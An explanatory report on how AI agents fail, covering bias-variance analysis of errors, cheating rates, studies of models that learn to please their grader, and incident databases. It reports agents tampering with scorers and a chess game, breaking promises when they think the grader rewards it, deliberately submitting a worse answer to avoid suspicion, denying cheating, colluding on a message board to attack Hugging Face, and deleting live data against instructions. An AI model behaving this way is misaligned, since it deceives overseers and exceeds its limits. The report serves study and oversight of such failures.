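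Vendors can reduce this risk by releasing an update to a few customers first. If the hypothetical vendor gave a new model to 1% of its customers for a week, the trial would cover 70,000 sessions. A steady flaw that affects 1 session in 10,000 would cause about seven failures on average, enough for the vendor to notice if customers report them. But the week would have only a 0.7% chance of including the bad day that exposes the shared flaw, so a gradual release offers little protection against the failures that spread furthest.

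Replacing a model also leaves in place whatever its agents have written into shared files. In one of Vaid's experiments, the record showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance of the cheat and penalised the agent responsible. Copying fell from 96% to 68%, so most agents still cheated. A firm that corrects its agents may therefore also have to find and remove the bad work they left in shared files.

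## Whether agent failures are accidents or the pursuit of a wrong goal

Before a firm can correct a faulty agent, it needs to know what kind of fault the agent has. Suppose an agent marks 40 new suppliers as verified without having checked any of them. It may have lost its place in a long task, or it may have learned in training that a finished list earns a high score whether or not the work was done. The accident record contains many failures like the first, but the second is closer to the kind described in the argument that an AI might pursue a goal its developers did not intend.

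*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) predicts that as AI takes on harder work, its failures will mostly resemble industrial accidents. In the paper's example, an AI that is supposed to run a nuclear plant drifts into reading French poetry, and the reactor melts down.

### Bias and variance

Hägele and colleagues run a model many times on the same task and compare the results with the right answer. They then split the error into a part that repeats from run to run (bias) and a part that varies (variance):

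error = bias² + variance

In the simplest version, error is the average squared distance between a model's results and the right answer. Bias is the distance between the average result and the right answer, and variance is the average squared distance between the results and their own average. Hägele and colleagues define error-incoherence as variance divided by total error. It is 0 if the model goes wrong in the same way every time, and 1 if its mistakes average out to zero.

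For example, imagine that two agents each pay the same $100 invoice many times.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Payments, each half the time | $170 or $90 | $107 or $99 |
| Average payment | $130 | $103 |
| Bias² | 30² = 900 | 3² = 9 |
| Variance | 40² = 1,600 | 4² = 16 |
| Error | 2,500 | 25 |
| Error-incoherence | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Agent A's error is 100 times as large as Agent B's, but their error-incoherence is the same because the ratio measures the mix of errors, not their size.

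### What the experiments found

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models, all from 2025 and since surpassed by newer models. The tasks were multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, safety questions such as how the model would respond to being disconnected, and real software bugs to fix using tools. The researchers usually ran each question at least 30 times.

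For the bug fixes, they recorded which automatic tests each fix passed. If a fix has to pass four tests, an agent that fails the same test every time has an error-incoherence of 0. An agent that fails one test at random each time is wrong just as often, but its error-incoherence is 0.75.

Error-incoherence rose with the length of the model's reasoning, or with the number of actions it took, in every setting. Harder questions might lead to longer reasoning, so Hägele and colleagues also split the runs of each question into a longer and a shorter half. The two halves were about equally accurate, but the errors in the longer half were more scattered. For most models, allowing more reasoning slightly reduced error-incoherence.

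Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall, and their errors on easy questions were more consistent. On the hardest questions, their errors were as scattered as those of smaller models or slightly more so, though that trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As these models grew, bias fell much faster than variance, so they learned the right target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

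If failures are mostly variance, averaging repeated attempts can help. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several of o4-mini's answers to the same question, the variance fell in proportion to the number of answers, and the bias did not change. For Agent A, averaging 16 payments would cut the error from 2,500 to 1,000, but averaging more could never bring it below 900. An agent acting in the real world often can't average its attempts, because it can't undo the first one.

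### Two objections

Critics replied that the ratio does not measure how much harm the consistent errors do. A powerful AI could make very few errors, most of them random, and still do great damage through the consistent ones.

The ratio can also make planned behaviour look like noise. Suppose an agent steals from an account in a share p of its runs. Its bias² is then p² and its variance is p(1 − p), so its error-incoherence is 1 − p. An agent that steals in 1 run out of 100 scores 0.99, which counts as almost entirely accidental, even if the agent plans each theft carefully.

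The other objection is that the link between long reasoning and scattered errors may come from the questions. For some questions, a short argument can make only one answer look plausible, while a long one can make several look plausible. The scatter would then appear whichever model answered, and comparing longer and shorter runs of the same question does not rule this out. This objection matters little to a firm that wants to know how today's agents will fail on long tasks, but it weakens the forecast for future AI, because a property of exam questions may not carry over to running a power plant.

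In a revised summary of their work, Hägele and colleagues now call the results "a piece of evidence" that failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of goals nobody trained for. They add that AI may still consistently pursue badly chosen goals that developers did train for, and that research on reward hacking is therefore relatively more important. The paper's abstract still makes the bolder prediction that AI will be less likely to pursue a misaligned goal consistently.

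Their experiments could not show much about badly chosen goals, because the tasks had clear right answers and scoring they considered sensible. Evidence about such goals has to come from tasks that an agent can cheat on.

### How often agents cheat

The AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests, in December 2026. It gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026) reports the full range in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*.

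| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file another team was still using and did not report the deletion. That could have been carelessness. But Gray Swan also counts it as a failure when an agent tampers with the program that scores its work, which is harder to explain as an accident because a random slip would seldom raise a score.

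The rates are rough. The plausible range for Claude Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, warns that human inspectors and AI judges can be unreliable at spotting reward hacking. That benchmark plants loopholes in tasks so that a program can detect when an agent uses one. Gray Swan also sells private evaluations to AI developers, although it says it pays for the public ones itself. These doubts matter when comparing models with similar rates, but they can hardly explain a gap between 0.8% and 62.8%.

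An average rate does not show how consistently a model cheats within each scenario. A model that cheats in every run of 16 scenarios and never in the other 9 has a rate of 64%, and so does a model that cheats in 64% of the runs of every scenario. An investigator could reliably reproduce the first model's cheating by rerunning any of the 16 scenarios, but the second model would cheat in only some of the reruns.

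The UK government's AI Security Institute found cheating in all five OpenAI and Anthropic models it tested in July 2026. According to *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese news report, the models tried to cheat in 7.8% to 14.1% of cybersecurity tests. In one test that a configuration error had made impossible, the model kept trying, and wrote and ran code that contacted internet services outside the institute's systems. This set off a security alert but did no damage. The behavior looks more like persistence than distraction. The institute cautions that cheating does not imply a humanlike intention to deceive, and says it depends heavily on how developers train a model. If that is right, developers can also reduce it.

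### Models that learn to please their grader

Cheating rates do not show why a model cheats. One possible reason is that training teaches it to pursue high scores from the automated process that grades its outputs. This is hard to detect because the grader usually rewards what the developers want, so a model pursuing high scores usually behaves like one pursuing the developers' goals.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by giving models false beliefs.

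1. They used a language model to write thousands of fictional documents, such as news articles and company memos. In these documents, the grader prefers one thing and another authority, such as OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite.
2. They trained one copy of the model under study on these documents, and another copy on documents with the preferences swapped.
3. They gave both copies the same tasks. If each copy does what it believes the grader prefers, the model is following the grader.

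The method was first tested on models trained to please a known authority. It usually identified whom a model served, though it worked less well for the model trained to please users. It was then applied to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. The early tests concerned trivial matters such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code. Later versions increasingly sided with the grader. Their choices in conflicts between other authorities, such as users and EU law, changed little.

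In a test of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool and then choose between keeping its promise and completing its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader believed to reward finishing the task | Grader believed to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. The same pattern appeared in a second task, where the model could falsify reports to a regulator. The gaps are more informative than the absolute rates, because both sets of documents discussed honesty at length and probably made the models more honest overall.

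This is good evidence that training can produce a model whose honesty depends on what it thinks will score well. But it comes from a single training run, and developers normally add safety training before releasing a model. The tasks were mostly short programming exercises, and training on fictional documents may have changed more than the beliefs it targeted.

The results also show why error-incoherence cannot determine whether a failure is an accident or the pursuit of a wrong goal. A model that breaks its promise in 9% of runs has an error-incoherence of 0.91 on that choice, so its lapses look almost random. But the comparison with the other copy shows that the rate of broken promises depends strongly on what the model believes about its grader.

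Hägele and colleagues disagree with Højmark and colleagues less than it seems. Hägele and colleagues predict that AI will seldom pursue goals that its training did not reward. The o3 versions pursued something their training did reward, and Hägele and colleagues say this kind of behavior remains a problem.

### What purpose changes

Purposeful errors do not average out over many tasks. Suppose Agent A pays 5,000 invoices of $100 a year. Its random errors will typically move the yearly total by only about $2,800, but its bias of $30 per invoice adds up to $150,000. Variance accounts for most of the error on a single invoice, but bias accounts for nearly all of it over a year. An agent that cheats whenever it benefits from cheating has this kind of bias, and other agents may copy it, as Vaid found among teammates. Random errors can also do lasting harm, since a deleted database stays deleted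 even if the next run doesn't repeat the mistake.

Repeating a task and accepting the majority result does not help if the model usually does the wrong thing. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) describes an experiment in which Palisade Research told o3 to win at chess against a program it could not beat. The model tampered with the game in 88% of its runs and never won fairly. If a firm ran such a model three times and accepted the majority result, it would accept tampering about 96% of the time. The same method would reduce the rate of an ordinary mistake from 12% to about 4%.

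An agent pursuing a wrong goal may also behave differently under investigation than it did in use, which undermines a basic assumption of accident inquiry. Fritz Hager could reproduce the Therac-25's fault because the machine responded to the same keystrokes in the same way whether or not it was treating a patient.

An agent that adjusts to its grader might behave differently when someone replays its task. Suppose it did the original work believing that only the finished result counted, but takes the replay for a check on its honesty. If its behaviour shifted as much as that of the late version of o3, it would break its promise 87% of the time in use but only 9% of the time in replays. An investigator who replayed the task ten times would then have a 39% chance of seeing no breach. A real replay would probably give weaker hints about the grader than thousands of planted documents, so the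 shift may be smaller.

Models sometimes recognise such situations. Højmark and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 treated a choice between the user's preference and the grader's as a test, and sided with the user. They also cite an Anthropic report on a Claude Mythos model that gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

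Questioning the agent may not help much either. Air accident investigators promise not to assign blame, partly so that pilots will speak openly, but nobody knows whether a similar promise would make a model more candid. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that most of the models in the British tests would not admit to cheating when asked.

Højmark and colleagues suspect that training a model against observed misbehaviour may mainly teach it what the grader checks. If so, the training could make later misbehaviour harder to find, a risk that does not arise when a cracked machine part is replaced.

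### Fraud and sabotage as the closer precedent

Industrial safety has dealt with insiders who deliberately act against the system, but it usually records these cases separately from accidents. Airbus's accident figures, for example, leave out Germanwings Flight 9525, which its copilot deliberately flew into a mountain in the French Alps in March 2015, killing all 150 people aboard. He had hidden his illness from the airline and locked the captain out of the cockpit. On the previous flight that morning, he had briefly set the autopilot's target altitude to 100 feet, apparently as a rehearsal. Nothing was wrong with the aircraft, so inspecting it would not have revealed the danger.

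Investigators of fraud and sabotage expect the person they are investigating to hide things, and several of their habits would suit AI agents.

| Practice in fraud cases | Equivalent for an AI agent |
|---|---|
| Secure the records before questioning the suspect | Copy logs that the agent cannot edit before asking it anything |
| Make unannounced checks | Examine samples of ordinary work instead of setting a test |
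| Require two people to approve a payment | Have a separate program approve it, preferably one that does not use the same model |
| Ask who gained | Ask which score or instruction the failure served |

Investigators of AI have one advantage over fraud examiners, who cannot make copies of an employee, give them different beliefs about what the boss rewards, and see which ones steal. Højmark and colleagues did roughly this with a model. However, their method requires retraining the model, which most firms that rent an agent from a vendor cannot do.

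Such a firm could try a simpler version by giving its agent 1,000 suppliers to verify and telling it that it will be judged on speed for half of them and on accuracy for the other half. If the agent skips about 30 checks in each half, the failures probably have little to do with what it expects to be rewarded for. If it skips 55 in one half and 5 in the other, they probably do. An agent that recognised the experiment could still behave well in both halves.

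The comparison with fraud fails on motive and punishment. An embezzler wants money for a life outside work, and the threat of prison may deter them. An agent may carry no aim from one session to the next, and nobody has shown that threats would deter it as they deter people. Dismissing a dishonest employee removes the problem, but a firm that ends one agent session and starts another gets the same model with the same habits. Fraud investigators may also see a motive in random errors. Long tasks seem to produce many of these, and a firm would waste its time treating each one as deliberate.

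A fraud inquiry can also stop too early, once it has found the culprit. If an agent marked suppliers as verified because training had rewarded finished lists, the agent did what it was trained to do and the grader scored what it was built to score. No component malfunctioned, so the failure is also an interaction accident. An investigator would need to gather evidence as a fraud examiner does, then ask, as an air accident investigator would, who designed the grader and why nobody noticed what it was rewarding.

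## What the incident record of AI agents shows so far

Most reports of AI agent failures so far have come from journalists, security researchers and the users who lost something. Several groups now collect these reports in databases, which are the closest thing to an accident record for AI agents. These databases allow a rough check of each part of the expected shift.

### The databases

The two main public databases, the AIAAIC repository and the AI Incident Database, cover all kinds of AI. According to Wang, Zhu and colleagues, who drew their 695 incidents from both, AIAAIC held 2,249 records in June 2026 and the AI Incident Database held 1,505. The two overlap little. One had 20 incidents with "agent" in the title and the other had 16, but only six were in both.

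Ecologists estimate how many fish live in a lake from the overlap between two catches. The same method would give about 53 such incidents (20 × 16 ÷ 6) if the two databases had found theirs independently, compared with the 30 they recorded between them. The true number is probably higher, because both databases rely on news reports and tend to pick up the same well-known cases.

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) is a narrower collection of 487 records that separates real harm from demonstrations, in which a researcher proves that an attack would work. In 336 records, a generative AI system took the action itself, and 81 of those (24%) involved real harm. This share depends on who publishes, so it does not measure the chance of harm. A single security research site supplied 75 of the 336 records, and without the ten largest sources the share rises to 40%. Kumar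 and colleagues work for a company that sells security products for agents, but they state these limits openly.

In the most thorough study, *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) collected incidents and tried to reproduce them. They found 253 incidents first reported between January 2025 and October 2026, then compared each with the most detailed source available. They corrected 76 records, and two conflicted with their sources. According to one headline, an AI agent had deleted a finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and attributed the deletion to human error.

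The final sample contains 199 incidents in which an action the agent chose had caused the harm. Of these, 89 were demonstrations by researchers, 28 came from companies' own tests, 10 were attack campaigns, and 72 did real harm. No attacker was involved in 62 of the 72. The agent was usually doing its assigned task and missed an ordinary hazard, such as a test database that was also the live one.

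The researchers then rebuilt 96 of the incidents offline, some of them more than once, for a total of 108 replications. Nearly all had a control version without the hazard. Agents using five current models caused the reported harm in 18% to 33% of runs, and in at most 1% of control runs. The low control rate was to be expected, because the researchers had checked beforehand that even a reckless agent could do no harm in the control versions. The reported 89% reproduction rate is also generous, because the five models repeated the harm at least once in only 57 of the 108 replications (53%). The rest of the 89% needed older or weaker models, or changes to the replication.

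AI models did most of the searching, labelling and building. One researcher checked the labels of 30 incidents and agreed with all of them.

### Three cases from 2026

In July, OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on hacking tasks in environments meant to be isolated. According to METR's investigation, which Wang, Alam and colleagues summarise, some agents had been given an impossible task. They looked for a way to cheat through an internal software repository and noticed other agents there. One of them opened a message board and asked for help. About 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, where they reached internal datasets and credentials.

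Wang, Alam and colleagues rebuilt the first step with 70 agents, half of which lacked a key they needed. When a configuration file listed a shared message board, 11 of the 35 agents without a key posted requests on it. When the file listed a read-only page instead, none of the 70 agents posted. In another run, 39 of 50 agents without a key posted although their instructions forbade messaging other agents. That run also included a sentence about scoring, so its result is not directly comparable with the earlier ones.

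Wang, Zhu and colleagues describe a Cursor coding agent that was doing a routine job on a test system at PocketOS. It used an access token that had been issued for managing web domains but also allowed deletions. In about nine seconds, it deleted the company's live database and all the backups stored with it.

In the third case, the agent that kept deleting emails from a Gmail inbox despite commands to stop had lost an earlier instruction. The user, a director of alignment at Meta, had told the agent, which was built on the OpenClaw agent program, only to suggest which emails to delete. The agent lost that instruction when it shortened its record of the conversation to save space, and it deleted more than 200 emails before she could reach her computer and end the program.

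### What aviation has that agents lack

The biggest gap is a count of use. The agent databases have no count of tasks to divide by, as aviation has of flights.

Another gap is that the agent databases depend mostly on what victims, researchers and companies choose to publish. Aviation has official crash investigations as well as voluntary reports, which NASA collects. Kumar and colleagues point out that NASA warns that these voluntary reports cannot be used to estimate how often something happens or whether it is becoming more common. Wang, Zhu and colleagues note that regulators are beginning to require reports of AI incidents, which could help.

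Independent investigations are rare, but there have been some. METR read the agents' transcripts in the Hugging Face case. Wang, Alam and colleagues mention an inquiry that Australia began in September 2026, after one of OpenAI's agents got into the government's health portals. In a forum post, *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) pointed out that OpenAI published its own brief report about a breach of its infrastructure on 19 July.

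Investigators' access to evidence often depends on the company's consent. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concerned the pace of research, not an accident, but it shows the conditions that can come with such consent. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. An accident investigator working under the same terms could publish a conclusion that outsiders could not check.

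AI agent incidents have no agreed severity scale like the one for nuclear events. Kumar and colleagues wanted to record financial losses and whether the harm was reversible, but too few sources included these details. Wang, Zhu and colleagues add that neither of the databases they used records how independently the agent was working or how many actions it had taken since a person last stepped in. An investigator would want both details to estimate a catch rate.

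### Rarer per task, or rarer per day

In the collection by Wang, Alam and colleagues, incidents without an attacker rose from 13 in 2025 to 77 in the first ten months of 2026, about a sevenfold increase in the yearly rate. If people gave agents more than seven times as much work in 2026, and the same share of failures became public, then agents failed less often for the same amount of work. Nobody has the figures to check either condition.

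The replications are a better test because they keep the hazard fixed and change the model. In 23 of them, an older or weaker model caused the harm but none of the five current models did. In one of these, a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, repeated a mistaken transfer of $441,000 from a digital wallet. Claude Sonnet 5.5, tested later, caused harm in 12% of runs on 63 replications, compared with 15% to 35% for the five current models on the same replications. This is fairly good evidence that newer models make known mistakes less often. However, the comparison leaves out the other 45 replications, 30 of them because Anthropic's safety filter returned empty replies. The test also covers only hazards that have already caused trouble.

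Capability tests measure failure differently. METR's time horizon is the length of task that METR predicts an agent will complete half the time, where length is the time a skilled person would need. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put it at up to 27 hours for public models, on new and harder tasks with checkable answers. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

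A supervisor would like to know how often the same agent fails at a one-hour task. That depends on how the risk of failure changes as tasks get longer. A simple formula covers two possibilities:

chance of failure = 1 − 0.5^((t/27)^k)

Here t is the task's length in human hours. If k is 1, the risk of failure is the same every hour. If k is below 1, the risk per hour falls as the task goes on, because an agent that gets through the early steps is less likely to fail later. Statisticians call this a Weibull curve and k its shape parameter.

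| Task length for a skilled person | Constant risk (k = 1) | Falling risk (k = 0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 0.4% | 1.9% |
| 1 hour | 2.5% | 6.7% |
| 8 hours | 19% | 26% |
| 27 hours | 50% | 50% |

Both curves fit the 27-hour figure exactly, but a firm that gives its agent 5,000 one-hour tasks a year would see about 130 failures on one curve and about 330 on the other. The midpoint therefore gives little information about rare failures.

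The length of task that agents complete 80% of the time would help to choose between the curves, because it would be 8.7 hours with constant risk and 5.3 hours with falling risk. But METR (2026) found that its 80% horizons depend more on how it models the data than its 50% horizons do. It publishes no 99% horizon because that would require many more tasks, including very short ones, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

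The curves may not hold for short tasks. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as those taking 30. If the risk of failure per minute were constant, the 2-minute tasks would fail about a fifteenth as often. The human times are also uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculated that a systematic error in them could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would put the 27 hours anywhere from 12 to 62.

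Whether an agent fails depends on the task as well as on luck. METR reports that on tasks of about two hours, which GPT-5 completed roughly half the time, the model always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Testers can easily find the tasks an agent always fails, so the failures that surprise a supervisor happen on tasks it usually completes.

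Failures per day can rise even when the failure rate per task is known. In a hypothetical firm, agents improve from a 3-hour horizon to a 27-hour one while risk stays constant.

| | Tasks a day | Length of each | Failure rate per task | Failures a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 10 | 1 hour | 21% | 2.1 |
| After, with more tasks | 100 | 1 hour | 2.5% | 2.5 |
| After, with longer tasks too | 100 | 8 hours | 19% | 19 |

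Between the first row and the last, failures per hour of work fall about ninefold, but failures per day rise about ninefold, so people have more failures to clean up each day.

A failed task is also different from an accident. Most failures on METR's tests are presumably just wrong answers, and an agent can cause harm while completing its task, as many did in the incidents above. The tests are cleaner than real work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models do worse on tasks set by its own employees than on METR's original ones.

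### More severe

The most common harm among the 72 real incidents was lost data, in 32 cases, followed by disclosed data and escapes from a restricted environment, with 10 each. These categories do not measure severity. Kumar and colleagues count one record per event however many people it affects, so a trend in the number of records does not show how large the worst event was.

Kumar and colleagues' registry at first seems to link autonomy with harm. The table gives the share of records that involved real harm, first as recorded in the 336 cases where a generative system acted, and then across all 487 records after they adjusted each group to have the same mix of demonstrations, attacks and accidents.

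| | Assistant | Asks for approval | Semi-autonomous | Fully autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As recorded | 8% | 8% | 24% | 54% |
| Same mix in each group | 42% | 41% | 34% | 45% |

When every group has the same mix of demonstrations and accidents, the steady rise disappears. Researchers mostly publish demonstrations against assistants, while the records of fully autonomous agents include many more accidents. The adjustment is rough because the group that asks for approval has only three cases that aren't demonstrations, but it shows that the first row can't be read as a measure of danger.

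One pattern fits the idea that autonomy makes failures harder to catch. Highly autonomous agents were involved in 35% of the incidents that Wang, Zhu and colleagues studied, but in 54 of the 60 where people could see the failure and had no real chance to stop it. They draw no conclusion about how common such failures are in use, because their sample reflects which incidents became public.

### Who decides that it was an interaction

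A learned agent has no complete specification, so careful people can disagree about whether it worked as designed, and therefore about whether a case was an interaction accident. The PocketOS agent said that it had "violated every principle I was given", which suggests that the agent was a faulty part. But the token allowed deletions, the hosting service executed a valid command, and one command could reach the backups. Someone who starts from those facts would call it an interaction accident.

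Wang, Alam and colleagues assigned each incident the cause closest to the agent's decision. For example, if an agent deleted the wrong database because its task was unclear, they recorded the cause as a wrong target, which draws attention to the agent and away from whoever wrote the task. The last column shows how each cause fits the definition of an interaction accident.

| Cause | Real incidents | Interaction accident? |
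|---|---|---|
| Wrong target, such as the wrong database or amount | 23 | Depends on why the agent chose it |
| Unchecked authority, where a person would have needed approval or had a limit | 21 | Yes |
| Goal overreach, where the agent went beyond its task | 10 | Depends on how clear the limits were |
| Instruction disregard, where it broke an explicit rule | 7 | Probably not |
| Other causes | 11 | Mixed |

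If only cases of unchecked authority count as interaction accidents, they make up 29% of the 72 incidents. Including wrong targets and goal overreach raises the share to 75%. The Replit deletion could fit more than one category, since the agent broke a code freeze and also worked on a database shared with the live app.

The labels are also uncertain. When a third AI model relabelled the 72 incidents without seeing the first labels, it chose the same cause for 55 of them. People can do better with effort, and two researchers on the Wang and Zhu team agreed closely on most of their categories, but only after more than sixteen rounds of revising the definitions.

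An experiment by Wang, Alam and colleagues provides evidence that does not depend on labels. They added a warning after each tool result that named the hazard and its consequence, for example, that running the tests would erase live data. The harm rate fell for all five models, and to 2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. It stayed between 83% and 98% when they instead added a note of the same length that did not mention the hazard. The high starting rate suggests that they chose replications in which agents were already failing. Even so, the agents mostly avoided the harm once they knew about it, which fits Leveson's account of accidents in which the controller has a wrong picture of the process.

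The data are not yet enough to show that interaction accidents are a growing share of incidents. Incidents without an attacker rose from 21% of the 199 in 2025 to 57% in 2026, but the absence of an attacker is only one feature that distinguishes an interaction accident from other failures, and two years is a short period. Both research groups also selected cases in ways that leave out ordinary breakdowns, such as a vendor's server crashing. Wang, Alam and colleagues excluded incidents caused by a vendor's infrastructure, and Wang, Zhu and colleagues kept only failures that arose between an agent and the people around it.
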